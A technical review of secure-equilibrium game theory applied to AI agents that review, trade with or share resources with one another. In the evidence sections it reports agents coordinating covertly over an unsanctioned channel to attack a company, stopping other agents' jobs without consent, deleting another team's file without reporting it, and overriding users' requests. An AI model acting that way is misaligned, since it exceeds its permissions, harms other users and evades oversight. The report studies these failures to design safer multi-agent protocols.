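In some experiments, agents can spend their own points to reduce another agent's, typically while contributing to a shared fund. Among humans, this option often sustains contributions. In the human study that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses for comparison, the option raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. Among the language-model agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

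The agents also aimed their punishment badly, since those who contributed more received more of it. The punishment an agent received in one round had little correlation with the punishment it dealt in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12 at every model size), so the agents weren't retaliating.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the same perverse effect. Agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on it. The rank correlation was −0.84, but it is based on only eleven models.

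These results are a problem for secure equilibria, which protect an agent only from others who won't accept a loss to harm it. An agent that gives up some of its own payoff to punish contributors is accepting such a loss. The experiments don't show that agents would wreck their own task to obstruct another agent's, but a designer shouldn't assume that language-model agents will harm others only when it doesn't lower their own payoff.

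### Retaliation compared with outside mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of making cooperation rational. The first was repetition, in which the same players meet again and can retaliate, and the number of rounds is random so nobody knows which is the last. The second was reputation, in which players keep meeting new partners and can see how each one has behaved before. The other two were a mediator that acts for the players who delegate to it, and contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do.

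In theory, each mechanism can support, with credible strategies, any combination of actions that leaves everyone better off than a given equilibrium of the original game. In practice, mediators and contracts worked best, and cooperation based on repetition deteriorated drastically when partners varied. All four mechanisms worked better in a simulated population where more successful models became more common, so the cooperation didn't depend on models being kind.

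The result weakens the practical case for relying on retaliation alone, at least in markets where agents rarely meet the same partner twice. But the two most successful mechanisms need somebody to run the mediator or enforce the payments, and secure equilibria are meant to avoid that need.

### Limiting the damage from threats

A credible threat can do damage when somebody carries it out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied one way to reduce that damage. An agent's owner gives it an extra goal that the owner doesn't share, so that others can threaten this goal instead of the owner's own goals. For example, an agent might care as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on negative advertising. If the rival burns the money, the owner is unharmed.

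The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat, and checked whether models responded to both in the same way. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both did much better than a simple prompt. The procedure, which detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and then asks the model to respond, had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model.

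Something similar might work in mutual review. Agent 2's owner could make it care about a rating from agent 1 as much as about approvals. Agent 1 could then answer refusals by withholding the rating, without blocking sound changes. It would have some leverage even when the platform makes it approve automatically. But agent 1 would have to trust that agent 2 cares about the rating, and agent 2's owner would have to accept a new weakness in its agent.

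## Whether the guarantee holds with three or more agents and with coalitions

When there are only two agents, any harm that one does falls on the other. With a third agent, a move that harms one may help another, so the definition of secure equilibrium has several versions. Two agents may also plan a harmful move together, which none of these versions covers because they let only one agent deviate at a time.

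### One review slot for two agents

Suppose agent 1 has time to review only one change before a release, and agents 2 and 3 have each submitted one. Agents 2 and 3 each earn 2 if agent 1 reviews their change and 0 otherwise, while agent 1 earns 1 either way. The payoffs are (1, 2, 0) if agent 1 picks agent 2's change and (1, 0, 2) if it picks agent 3's. Agents 2 and 3 have no moves.

De Pril and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to distinguish two conditions that are equivalent in two-player games. A deviation is payoff-neutral if it leaves the deviator's own payoff unchanged.

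- A **secure equilibrium**, in the usual sense, is a Nash equilibrium in which no player has a costless deviation that harms at least one other player and helps none.
- A **strongly secure equilibrium** is a Nash equilibrium in which no player has a costless deviation that harms any other player.

If agent 1 has picked agent 2's change, it can switch to agent 3's without lowering its own payoff. Agent 2's payoff then falls from 2 to 0, and agent 3's rises from 0 to 2. The usual definition doesn't count this deviation because it helps agent 3, so (1, 2, 0) is secure. The stricter definition does count it, so (1, 2, 0) is not strongly secure. The same reasoning applies to (1, 0, 2), so both outcomes are secure but the game has no strongly secure equilibrium.

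The secure equilibrium gives agent 2 little protection here, because agent 1 can drop agent 2 at any moment and agent 2 can't retaliate. If agent 1 has even a slight reason to favour agent 3, such as a common owner, agent 2 will probably lose its slot.

The confusion between the two conditions goes back to the original paper, where Chatterjee and colleagues extended their notion to any number of players. They defined it by the stricter condition and then stated the weaker one as equivalent. Their own example shows that the two differ. Player 1 can send the token to player 2's target or to player 3's, and wins either way. Chatterjee and colleagues call both outcomes secure, but neither is secure under their definition, because player 1 can always switch targets and make the other winning player lose. De Pril and colleagues corrected this in 2014. They kept the name "secure" for the weaker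 condition, since an equilibrium that meets the stricter one may not exist even in games this simple.

Some descriptions of secure equilibrium still don't match the formal definition. Mizuno and colleagues, for example, introduce it as a profile in which no player can lower any other player's payoff without lowering her own, but formally define a weaker condition. Anyone who relies on a "secure" protocol for several agents needs to know which of the two conditions its designers proved.

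Both conditions can give odd results when the slot game changes slightly. If agent 1 may also leave the slot empty, a strongly secure equilibrium exists, but it is the one in which agent 1 reviews nothing, because deviating from it can only help. Reviewing either change is no longer secure even in the usual sense, since agent 1 could leave the slot empty without losing anything or helping anyone.

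Now suppose that agent 1 must review exactly one change every day, forever, and that agents 2 and 3 each win if agent 1 reviews their changes infinitely often. If agent 1 alternates between them, everyone wins. This schedule is fair, but it isn't secure under the usual definition, because agent 1 could stop reviewing agent 3's changes and still win, and this wouldn't help agent 2, who is already winning. The unfair schedule of reviewing only agent 2's changes is secure, because agent 1 can harm agent 2 only by switching to agent 3's changes, which would help agent 3.

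For designers who want everyone to succeed, though, the two definitions agree as long as players can only win or lose. When all of them win, nobody's payoff can rise, so a deviation that harms someone helps no one, and both definitions count it as harmful. Every winning secure equilibrium is therefore strongly secure, however many players there are. The definitions differ only when somebody is already losing or when payoffs are numerical.

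### When a secure equilibrium exists

De Pril and colleagues prove two existence theorems for the weaker notion. The first allows chance to affect where the token goes next. It requires countably many vertices, finitely many choices at each, and bounded, continuous payoffs. Continuity roughly means that the distant future has little effect on the payoffs, and it holds in games of fixed length and games with discounted payoffs. The second theorem excludes chance but allows any number of vertices and choices, if each player's payoff takes only finitely many values. It covers every graph game with Büchi or parity objectives, so every version of the review game in which agents can only win or lose has a secure equilibrium.

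The proof of the second theorem builds the players' spite into their payoffs. If uᵢ is player i's original payoff, its new payoff is

uᵢ − δ × (the sum of the other players' payoffs),

where δ is small enough that no amount of harm to others can make up for a loss of one's own. For three players who each win or lose, the proof sets δ at 1/6. A player then gets 1 for winning and pays 1/6 for each other winner, so the most it can save by harming others is 1/3. A Nash equilibrium of the new game is a secure equilibrium of the old one. Such a Nash equilibrium exists because the players can threaten to join forces against whoever deviates first.

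Chatterjee and colleagues observed that no single adjustment of this kind works for all games, because δ would have to be smaller than every difference in payoff that a player might care about. If payoffs take only finitely many values, there is a smallest difference between them, and δ can be set below it.

Both proofs give a slightly stronger kind of equilibrium, which De Pril and colleagues call sum-secure. It is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent can deviate to lower the other agents' total payoff without also lowering its own. The usual definition would let agent 1 reduce agent 2's payoff by 2 as long as agent 3 gained 0.01, but the sum-secure condition forbids this. It still permits the switch in the slot game, because the other agents' total stays at 2.

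Sum-security can also favour wasteful outcomes. Suppose agent 3's change is worth only 1, so the possible payoffs are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Only the second is sum-secure, because agent 1 could switch from the first and lower the others' total from 2 to 1, while switching from the second would raise it. The condition therefore selects the outcome in which agent 1 reviews the less valuable change. After removing choices that would lower the payoff their owner can guarantee, the proof of the first theorem likewise builds the equilibrium around the remaining outcome with the lowest total payoff.

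The existence of a secure equilibrium is therefore no evidence of cooperation. A designer needs to know whether there is a secure equilibrium in which particular players win, and Mizuno and colleagues study this question.

### Retaliation that needs other agents

In an example from Mizuno and colleagues, three players each own one vertex and pass a token among them. A player can send the token to either of the other two vertices or to an exit that ends the game with only one winner. Player 1's exit gives the win to player 3, player 2's to player 1, and player 3's to player 2. If the token keeps visiting all three vertices, everyone wins.

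The players agree to pass the token from player 1 to player 2 to player 3 and back to player 1. Suppose player 1 skips player 2 and sends the token straight to player 3. If player 1 kept doing this forever, player 3 would lose, because it needs the token to keep visiting player 2's vertex. Under the agreement, player 3 therefore uses its exit at once. Players 1 and 3 then lose, and player 2 wins.

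This profile is a secure equilibrium, but its threat is not credible. Player 3 gives up its own win to punish a single departure, even though it could send the token back to player 1. The agreed route would then resume and everyone would win.

No one has proved that deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists is much harder with many players than with two. Besides the bounds for Büchi and parity objectives, Mizuno and colleagues show that the problem is in NP for co-Büchi objectives, where a player wins if the token visits certain bad vertices only finitely often. Their hardness results for parity objectives hold even with two players, so the known difficulty comes from the objectives, not the number of players.

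### Agents that deviate together

*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* introduced the **strong secure equilibrium**, in which no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. More precisely, no coalition has a harmful deviation, which is a joint change of strategy that leaves every member with at least its old payoff and some player outside the coalition with less. This notion is different from the similarly named "strongly secure equilibrium".

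A single player counts as a coalition of one, so a strong secure equilibrium in which everyone wins is also strongly secure. The single-slot game therefore has no strong secure equilibrium either, because agent 1, acting alone, can harm one of the others.

*Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) proposes a still harsher condition. In a **doomsday equilibrium**, everyone wins, and each player's strategy ensures that if that player loses, everybody loses, whatever the others do. In the paper's first three-player example, three countries stay at peace until one attacks another. The victim can then punish both of the others, including the one that did nothing. With two players, a doomsday equilibrium is the same as a winning secure equilibrium. With more, every doomsday equilibrium is a strong secure equilibrium, because a coalition that makes an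 outsider lose also makes its own members lose.

Three versions of code review with three agents show how these notions differ. In each version, an agent wins if its changes get the necessary approvals infinitely often.

| Whose approval a change needs | Safe from any single agent (strongly secure) | Safe from coalitions (strong secure) | Doomsday equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| either of the other two agents | yes | no | no |
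| one particular agent, arranged in a ring | yes | yes | no |
| both of the other agents | yes | yes | yes |

In this version of the game, each agent's changes need approval from only one of the other two agents. If everyone approves everything, one agent that starts refusing harms nobody, since the other two can still approve each other's changes. But agents 1 and 2 can approve each other's changes and refuse all of agent 3's. Agent 3 can't retaliate, because neither of them needs its approval. No strategy for agent 3 changes this, so the game has no strong secure equilibrium in which all three win.

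Suppose three agents review each other's changes in a ring, where agent 1 reviews agent 2's changes, agent 2 reviews agent 3's, and agent 3 reviews agent 1's. Each agent approves at first, and from then on treats the changes it reviews the way its own reviewer treated its changes. If agent 1 refuses agent 2's changes, agent 2 refuses agent 3's, and agent 3 then refuses agent 1's. Refusals continue around the ring until they reach the agent that started them, so no coalition can harm an outsider without at least one of its own members being harmed.

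A coalition can still do damage if it sacrifices a member. Suppose agents 1 and 3 form a coalition. Agent 1 refuses agent 2's changes while agent 3 keeps approving agent 1's. Agent 2 then refuses agent 3's changes, so agents 2 and 3 lose and agent 1 wins. Strong secure equilibrium doesn't rule out this attack, because agent 3 loses. But if one company runs agents 1 and 3 and cares only about agent 1, the company loses nothing it values by attacking.

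Here, each agent can approve the others' changes only while both of them approve its own. If agent 3 loses either approval, it stops approving, so agents 1 and 2 lose as well. The company that runs agents 1 and 3 now gains nothing by attacking agent 2.

The last version also breaks most easily. One crashed agent stops all merging, whereas under the first version a crash harms no other agent, which is immunity to a single deviator, the t part of (k,t)-robustness. The dependence that lets an agent retaliate also lets a fault spread. A designer has to judge whether collusion or malfunction is the greater danger, and for today's agents it may well be malfunction.

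Another example from Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues suggests a way to avoid part of this trade-off. Three players each hold information that the others want, and in each round a player can share with both of the others or with neither. A player loses only if both of the others eventually stop sharing. Two players can't keep supplying each other while cutting off the third, because whatever one shares reaches both of the others. If two players stop sharing, the third can stop too, and then all three lose. A doomsday equilibrium therefore exists even though each player needs only one of the others to keep sharing. In code review, an agent might similarly have to approve or refuse all pending changes as a batch, though this would be a poor rule if some of the changes were bad.

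The same game has a doomsday equilibrium in which player 1 shares nothing and still wins, because players 2 and 3 share with everyone. So security against harm doesn't ensure that the work is divided evenly.

### Stopping trade in place of a trusted third party

A simple sale shows why exchanges are difficult to secure. Alice can transfer a house to Bob, who can then pay or keep the money. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues point out that the only secure equilibrium is for neither to send anything. If Alice can confirm or cancel the whole exchange at the end, both can safely go through with it, because she will cancel if Bob doesn't pay. In practice, a trusted third party would have to carry out the cancellation.

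*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* studies when agents can do without such a party. It defines a protocol as safe if no alliance can wrong an outsider without wronging one of its own members, and proves that a protocol is safe exactly when every way of following it is a strong secure equilibrium in which nobody is wronged.

The endless exchange among Alice, Bob and Charlie is the main example. Each has an item for each of the others in every round, and the three take turns as intermediary for the other two. An agent is wronged in either of two cases:

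- It has sent an item and never receives the one due in return.
- Its exchanges stop, and it has not managed to cheat anyone.

The second case makes the definition deliberately pessimistic, because an agent that steals once successfully counts as satisfied even if nobody ever trades with it again.

If Charlie helps Alice cheat Bob and Bob then stops trading with both of them, Alice is satisfied because she has stolen an item. Charlie has stolen nothing and has lost her trade with Bob, so she is wronged, and the alliance does not count as a successful attack.

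The order of the trades seems to matter, however. If Bob's items for Alice and Charlie were both on their way at the same time, they could help each other cheat him. Each would have stolen something, and by the definition neither would be wronged. The protocol must therefore let Bob see how one trade ends before he sends the next item.

The analysis also assumes that no agent sends its item for the next round before it has received both items for the current one. This keeps the game finite because the model needs to track only six items. For AI agents that trade data or computing time, the assumption is in effect a limit on credit, which would be sensible anyway.

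As in the earlier games, the protection depends on repetition, and Charlie could help Alice for free if the three traded only once.

### A protocol with a third party in reserve

The paper applies the same method to the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, which lets Alice send Bob a message in such a way that neither can later deny the exchange. A normal run has four steps:

1. Alice sends the message in encrypted form, with signed evidence that it came from her.
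2. Bob returns a signed receipt.
3. Alice sends the key that decrypts the message, again with signed evidence.
4. Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

After step 3, Bob has everything he wants and could skip step 4. If he does, Alice can give the key to a trusted third party before an agreed deadline. The third party publishes the key with a signed confirmation, which replaces the receipt Alice is missing. The confirmation also gives Bob proof of origin, so Alice can't gain by going to the third party without sending Bob the key.

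The model has four players: Alice, Bob, the third party and the communication network. Alice is wronged if Bob gets his proof and she never gets hers, and Bob is wronged in the reverse case. The third party counts as wronged if either of them is, so it will never join an attack. This condition represents trust in the model. In the exchange with Charlie, nobody has such an objective, so Charlie's own interests have to keep her honest.

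The network has no interests of its own, so it might help anyone. It can delay messages between Alice and Bob for any finite time, but must eventually deliver each one. The paper builds this rule into the game by making the network lose, and everyone else win, whenever it withholds a message forever. Attacks that depend on permanent loss therefore don't count. The same approach could model a platform that hosts AI agents and may favour some of them within the limits of its contract.

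Other researchers had already verified the protocol against conditions they worked out by hand, including conditions for when the network colludes with one party. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* observes that these conditions are equivalent to requiring a strong secure equilibrium. The equilibrium approach therefore reveals no new flaw in this case. But with this approach the designer only has to specify what would wrong each participant, because the definition already covers every coalition.

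### The cost of checking every coalition

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 2 non-empty coalitions that leave out at least one player. That is 6 coalitions for three players, 1,022 for ten and more than a million for twenty. For parity objectives, *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* gives an algorithm that checks a finished protocol by going through the coalitions and the possible combinations of winners. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed number of players, but grows slightly faster than 2²ⁿ as the number of players increases.

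Finding a protocol is harder than checking one. Brice shows that deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists is PSPACE-complete for parity objectives. If a separate automaton defines each player's objective, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Designers often need such automata, for instance to record who owes whom an item in the three-way exchange.

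Doomsday equilibria can be much easier to find, because each player must be able to retaliate alone. For Büchi objectives, the algorithm solves a game for each player against all the others, then searches for a path on which everyone wins and can still retaliate. This takes polynomial time. The problem is PSPACE-complete for safety objectives and in PSPACE for parity objectives. It remains decidable when players see only part of the game.

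A designer can therefore realistically check every coalition when there are only a few agents with simple objectives. This isn't feasible for an open marketplace with thousands of agents, unless its structure allows a general argument, as the ring does.

### Evidence from groups of AI agents

AI agents have already deviated jointly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that communicated over an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation and coordinated an attack on an outside company. An analysis that lets only one agent deviate at a time would miss such behaviour.

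Groups can also do badly when no agents conspire. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user while sharing a limited resource. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table gives results, as a percentage of the best achievable value, for two Anthropic models in the two settings closest to software work.

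| Setting | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| 4 developers share test machines before a release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

The second setting is a more realistic version of the single-slot game. Four agents each want to fix a faulty change and merge it before a deadline, but the test machines can't handle all the changes in time. The coordinator almost always merged more valuable changes first. When separate agents did the merging, the more valuable change in a pair came first only 19% to 49% of the time.

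Some agents also took resources from each other. In the shared-budget setting, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen model stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether agents had consented, although it was one of the models being compared, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human judgements.

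Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that stops one user's job harms that user but frees part of the budget, which may help another. The usual definition of secure equilibrium doesn't rule out this kind of deviation, and neither does the sum-secure condition if the total rises. Only the strongly secure condition would protect the user whose job was stopped, but a strongly secure equilibrium may not exist when the budget can't cover everyone.

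In the same setting, Paliskara and colleagues link the lower scores of larger teams to how many agents took part, when they started and especially how much they spent on work they never finished. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Different team sizes used different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Low participation is still a bad sign for any agreement that relies on the whole group to retaliate against a deviator.

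In a third setting, agents arranged shared food orders and bookings. At least one agent overrode another user's explicit request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Many requests had arrived too late. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had the request in view when it committed to the order in only 47% to 67%. These agents were not choosing to harm anyone, so a threat of retaliation would have done little to change their behaviour.

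The remedies that worked were organisational. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and bookings with Claude Opus 5, 73.1% succeeded if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun. In the release setting, a team lead and a shared priority order raised both Claude models to 97% of the best achievable value, though each scenario was run only five times. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order alone. Such remedies need a platform operator or a manager whom all the users accept, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents meeting in a shared workspace may have neither.

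## Whether the guarantee holds when objectives are only partly specified

Every definition of secure equilibrium takes the agents' objectives as given. This suits two processes whose specifications an engineer wrote, but agent 1's developer can often only guess agent 2's objective. Agent 2's owner may keep its goals secret, its instructions may be too vague to turn into a formula, or training may have given it aims that nobody intended. The developer must then use a modelled objective, φ₂, which may differ from agent 2's real objective, R₂.

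### When the model of the other agent is wrong

Agent 1's retaliating strategy ensures that φ₂ implies φ₁, so if agent 2 meets its modelled objective, agent 1 wins too. But agent 1 needs this to hold for R₂. It does if every play that satisfies R₂ also satisfies φ₂, because then

R₂ → φ₂ → φ₁.

Chatterjee and colleagues assume known objectives, so this inclusion condition is this report's own derivation from their definition, not one of their theorems. Under the condition, agent 2 may be harder to satisfy than the developer's model implies, but it must not have ways of winning that the developer has overlooked.

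Inclusion ensures only that agent 2 can't win while agent 1 loses. For agent 1 to be secure in the agreement, the agreed play must also satisfy R₂. Otherwise agent 2 is already losing and can refuse agent 1's changes without doing any worse.

In the mutual-review game, the modelled objective is infinitely many approvals. If both agents have agreed to copy and agent 1 does so, the result depends on agent 2's actual objective.

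| Agent 2's real objective | Inclusion holds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| from some point on, all its changes are approved | yes | both agents win, and agent 2 can't harm agent 1 without losing |
| infinitely many approvals, while agent 1 gets only finitely many | yes | agent 2 can't win, so it loses nothing by refusing everything |
| at least 100 approvals | no | agent 2 can collect 100 approvals, then refuse forever and still win |
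| a stalled project | no | agent 2 wins by refusing everything |

The second objective is openly hostile, yet it satisfies the inclusion condition. Copying ensures that agent 2 never achieves its objective while agent 1 loses, but there is no agreement that agent 2 would want to keep.

### Harm that the victim's own specification leaves out

The model of agent 1's own objective can be wrong too. If R₁ is what agent 1's owner really wants, full protection requires the longer chain

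R₂ → φ₂ → φ₁ → R₁.

A developer should specify the other agent's objective broadly, so that it includes every way that agent might be satisfied, and the objective of their own agent, agent 1, strictly, so that meeting the specification is enough. Both precautions make a retaliating strategy harder to find, because agent 1 has to guarantee a stricter objective in more situations.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an example from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models. An agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the other team's specification covered only approvals, this deletion wouldn't count as harm, and no retaliating strategy would have to respond to it.

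Users often complain about damage of this kind. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 43.4% as overeagerness. The figures can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody has verified the reports and people rarely post about agents that behave well, but they suggest what a specification should try to cover.

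Suppose agent 1's developer adds the requirement that agent 2 delete agent 1's files only finitely often. Agent 1 must then permanently stop approving after some number of deletions. It can forgive ten, for example, but it can't resume approving after every deletion, because agent 2 could then keep deleting files forever and still win. If the specification forbids even one deletion, agent 1 has to stop approving after the first, even if it was accidental.

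The mutual-review game also leaves out the people who use the software. Two agents that copy each other approve every change, sound or not, until one of them refuses. Both objectives are met even if the code gets steadily worse. The users aren't players, so harming them can't make the equilibrium insecure.

### Covering several possible objectives

A developer who can't identify agent 2's objective may still be able to list the plausible candidates, C₁ to Cₖ. Agent 1 can protect itself against all of them with a strategy that ensures

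(C₁ or C₂ or … or Cₖ) → φ₁.

This treats agent 2 as satisfied if any candidate objective is met, so the usual algorithms still apply. Büchi candidates add little difficulty because they combine into a single Büchi objective whose target set is the union of theirs. For the agreement to be secure whichever candidate is real, the agreed play also has to satisfy every candidate, so that agent 2 always has something to lose.

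Sometimes this repair is easy. Suppose agent 2 alternately proposes new features and new tests, and the developer believes it cares only about features. Agent 1 might then retaliate by refusing features while still approving tests, which it finds useful. If agent 2 instead cares about tests, it can refuse everything from agent 1 and still win. Agent 1 can cover both possibilities by refusing both kinds of change when it retaliates and approving both otherwise.

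The repair has a much bigger drawback if the second candidate is "at least 100 approvals". After the hundredth approval, agent 2 may already have met its objective, and agent 1 can't force it to keep approving. A strategy that protects agent 1 against both candidates can therefore give at most 99 approvals, so agent 2 loses under either candidate and has no reason to cooperate.

The algorithm for finding secure equilibria gives the same answer. The game graph must now include a count of agent 2's approvals, up to 100. Every vertex after the hundredth approval belongs to W₀₁, the set of vertices from which agent 2 can guarantee that it wins and agent 1 loses. Once the algorithm deletes these vertices, no remaining path lets both agents win. The starting vertex therefore moves from W₁₁ to W₀₀, where the best secure payoff is (0, 0).

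Stopping at 99 protects agent 1 only in that agent 2 loses too. If agent 2 is a copying agent that actually wants endless approvals, stopping ends an agreement that would have worked. Agent 1 would do better to keep copying and accept the risk, unless it loses something by approving changes.

A better solution is to change the game so that agent 2 can still lose what it has gained. Suppose either agent can revert the other's merged changes, and agent 2 needs 100 changes to remain in the code base. Agent 1 then keeps its leverage after the hundredth approval, because it can remove a change if agent 2 starts refusing.

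Longer lists of candidate objectives for agent 2 leave less room for cooperation. If the list includes an objective that a single approval would satisfy, agent 1 can never approve anything. If it includes one that is satisfied whatever happens, agent 1 has to guarantee φ₁ against every possible behaviour, which is worst-case protection. A developer who can assign probabilities to the candidates can leave out the least likely ones, and the protection then holds with at least the combined probability of the rest.

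### Numerical payoffs and near-ties

When payoffs are numbers, the model can include the right objective but assign it a slightly wrong value. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* studies games in which each edge has a reward for every player. A player's payoff may be the highest or lowest reward on the path, the highest or lowest reward that keeps recurring, the long-run average, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less.

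The paper proves that a secure equilibrium always exists for these payoffs. For each player, the proof uses a zero-sum game in which that player seeks the best outcome under its lexicographic ranking and the opponent tries to prevent it. For long-run averages, discounted sums and recurring rewards, the resulting strategies need at most |V| + 2 memory states, where |V| is the number of vertices.

A designer can also ask whether some secure equilibrium gives each player a payoff within a chosen range. Answering this takes polynomial time when payoffs are based on the highest, lowest or recurring rewards. For long-run averages the problem is in both NP and co-NP, and for discounted sums the paper links it to a difficult open problem.

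These results assume exact payoffs. In the paper's first example, player 1 can either take an outcome worth (4, 4) or let player 2 choose between (4, 3) and (3, 2). The table adds a small error, so the first outcome actually gives player 1 either 4.01 or 3.99.

| Player 1 | Player 2's plan | Secure with exact payoffs | Secure if player 1 really gets 4.01 | Secure if player 1 really gets 3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
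| takes (4, 4) | (3, 2) | yes | yes | yes |
| takes (4, 4) | (4, 3) | no | yes | no |
| passes | (4, 3) | yes | no | yes |
| passes | (3, 2) | no | no | no |

An error of 0.01 changes the answer in two of the four rows, because player 1 gets exactly 4 either way and the adversarial tie-breaking rule determines the answer. The answer in the first row stays the same under both errors, because player 2's threat would lower player 1's payoff by a full point, far more than the error.

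Breaking the tie can also turn a deviation that looks harmless into a serious problem. Suppose an agreement gives each agent 10, and agent 2 has a deviation that gives itself 9.9 and leaves agent 1 with 2. In the model, the agreement is secure against this deviation because agent 2 would lose 0.1. But if the model understates agent 2's payoff from deviating by 0.2, the true payoff is 10.1. Agent 2 then gains 0.1 by deviating while agent 1 loses 8, so the agreement isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

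Games with only wins and losses avoid this problem because a small error can't close the gap between 0 and 1. But someone still has to decide which plays count as wins, and a mistake there can violate the inclusion condition.

### Safety margins

A designer can require a safety margin, so that every harmful deviation lowers the deviator's modelled payoff by at least m. If each modelled payoff may be wrong by up to e, the difference between two payoffs may be wrong by up to 2e, so a harmful deviation is certain to lower the deviator's true payoff if m is greater than 2e. In the last example, protection against errors of 0.2 in both of agent 2's payoffs requires a margin of more than 0.4, but the agreement has a margin of only 0.1.

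Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020), in *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, prove a similar result for Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, announces its strategy and the other, the follower, chooses the best response for itself. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the leader has to expect the one that is worst for the leader. This resembles the tie-breaking rule in secure equilibrium, although the leader does not try to harm the follower.

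In the main example, the leader can go left or right. If it goes left, the follower chooses between an outcome that gives both players 10 and one that gives the follower 9 and the leader 0. The follower should choose the first, so the leader expects 10. But if the payoffs are wrong by up to 0.6, the second outcome can be better for the follower, which leaves the leader with 0. If the leader goes right, it expects only 8, but it still gets more than 7.4 with errors of that size. In this game, the safety margin therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff from 10 to 8.

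Balachander and colleagues show that small errors can cause arbitrarily large losses in such games. They also prove that if a strategy guarantees the leader c against every response within 2ε of the follower's best, it still guarantees more than c − ε when every payoff may be wrong by up to ε. Their algorithm finds how far the follower's response can fall short of its best while the leader can still secure more than a chosen payoff. A designer could use it to find how wrong the model can be before an agreement is no longer worth having.

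Guarantees in zero-sum games are much less fragile. A strategy that guarantees a long-run average of c against every opponent still guarantees more than c − δ when the rewards are wrong by up to δ. Neither this guarantee nor worst-case protection depends on what the opponent wants, so errors about the opponent's payoffs don't affect them.

Requiring a fixed margin is too strict for the version of mutual review in which each agent's payoff is its long-run share of approvals. When agent 1 copies agent 2, any deviation that lowers agent 1's share lowers agent 2's share by the same amount. Small deviations therefore reduce both shares only slightly, and no positive margin holds for all of them. If agent 2's payoffs may be wrong by up to e, it can lower agent 1's share by at most 2e without being certain to lose by it. The possible harm grows in proportion to the error, whereas in the earlier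 example an error of 0.2 exposed agent 1 to a loss of 8.

Suppose, for example, that the model leaves out the effort of reviewing, and that refusing a change without reading it saves agent 2 effort worth 0.2 of an approval. If agent 1 always approves, agent 2 gains by refusing everything. If agent 1 copies agent 2, each refusal loses agent 2 an approval and saves it effort worth only 0.2 of one, so agent 2 still does worse by refusing.

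Agent 1 could increase the protection by refusing two changes for every one that agent 2 refuses. Agent 2 would then lose twice as much from a small deviation as agent 1 does, which halves the harm that agent 2 could profitably do. But the losses from mistakes would double too. If both agents used this rule, one accidental refusal would lead to two, then four, until neither agent approved anything. They would need a way to recognise a deserved refusal, as in contrite tit-for-tat.

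### Agents that keep their preferences private

Agents could tell each other enough about their preferences to find an agreement instead of guessing. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* gives two players a way to do this without fully revealing their private rankings of the outcomes. Both players know the game and the possible outcomes, such as which of two events happens first.

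A mediator goes through the outcomes one at a time:

1. It asks each player for the vertices from which that player cannot force an outcome it strictly prefers to the one under consideration.
2. It looks for a path to that outcome that stays within both players' answers. On such a path, neither player can do better by leaving.
3. If it finds one, it asks each player for a strategy that the other can use to punish that player for leaving the path.

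Either player can stop the process before its answers reveal a chosen secret about its preferences. The paper proves that every set of answers remains consistent with at least one ranking for which the secret is true and one for which it is false. If neither player stops, the mediator either finds a Nash equilibrium or shows that none exists. In a package-delivery example, the protocol found non-trivial equilibria without violating the players' privacy.

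Agent 1's developer would gain a lot from such a protocol, but it depends on honest answers. Agent 2 could claim that it can't improve on an outcome when it can, or supply a punishment that wouldn't hurt it. The protocol prescribes how players answer but gives them no reason to answer truthfully.

The treatment of incomplete preferences is also optimistic when objectives are only partly specified. A player may regard two outcomes as incomparable, in which case moving from one to the other doesn't count as a profitable deviation. This makes sense if the player really has no preference between them. But if the developer doesn't know which outcome agent 2 prefers, the cautious assumption is that agent 2 may prefer either.

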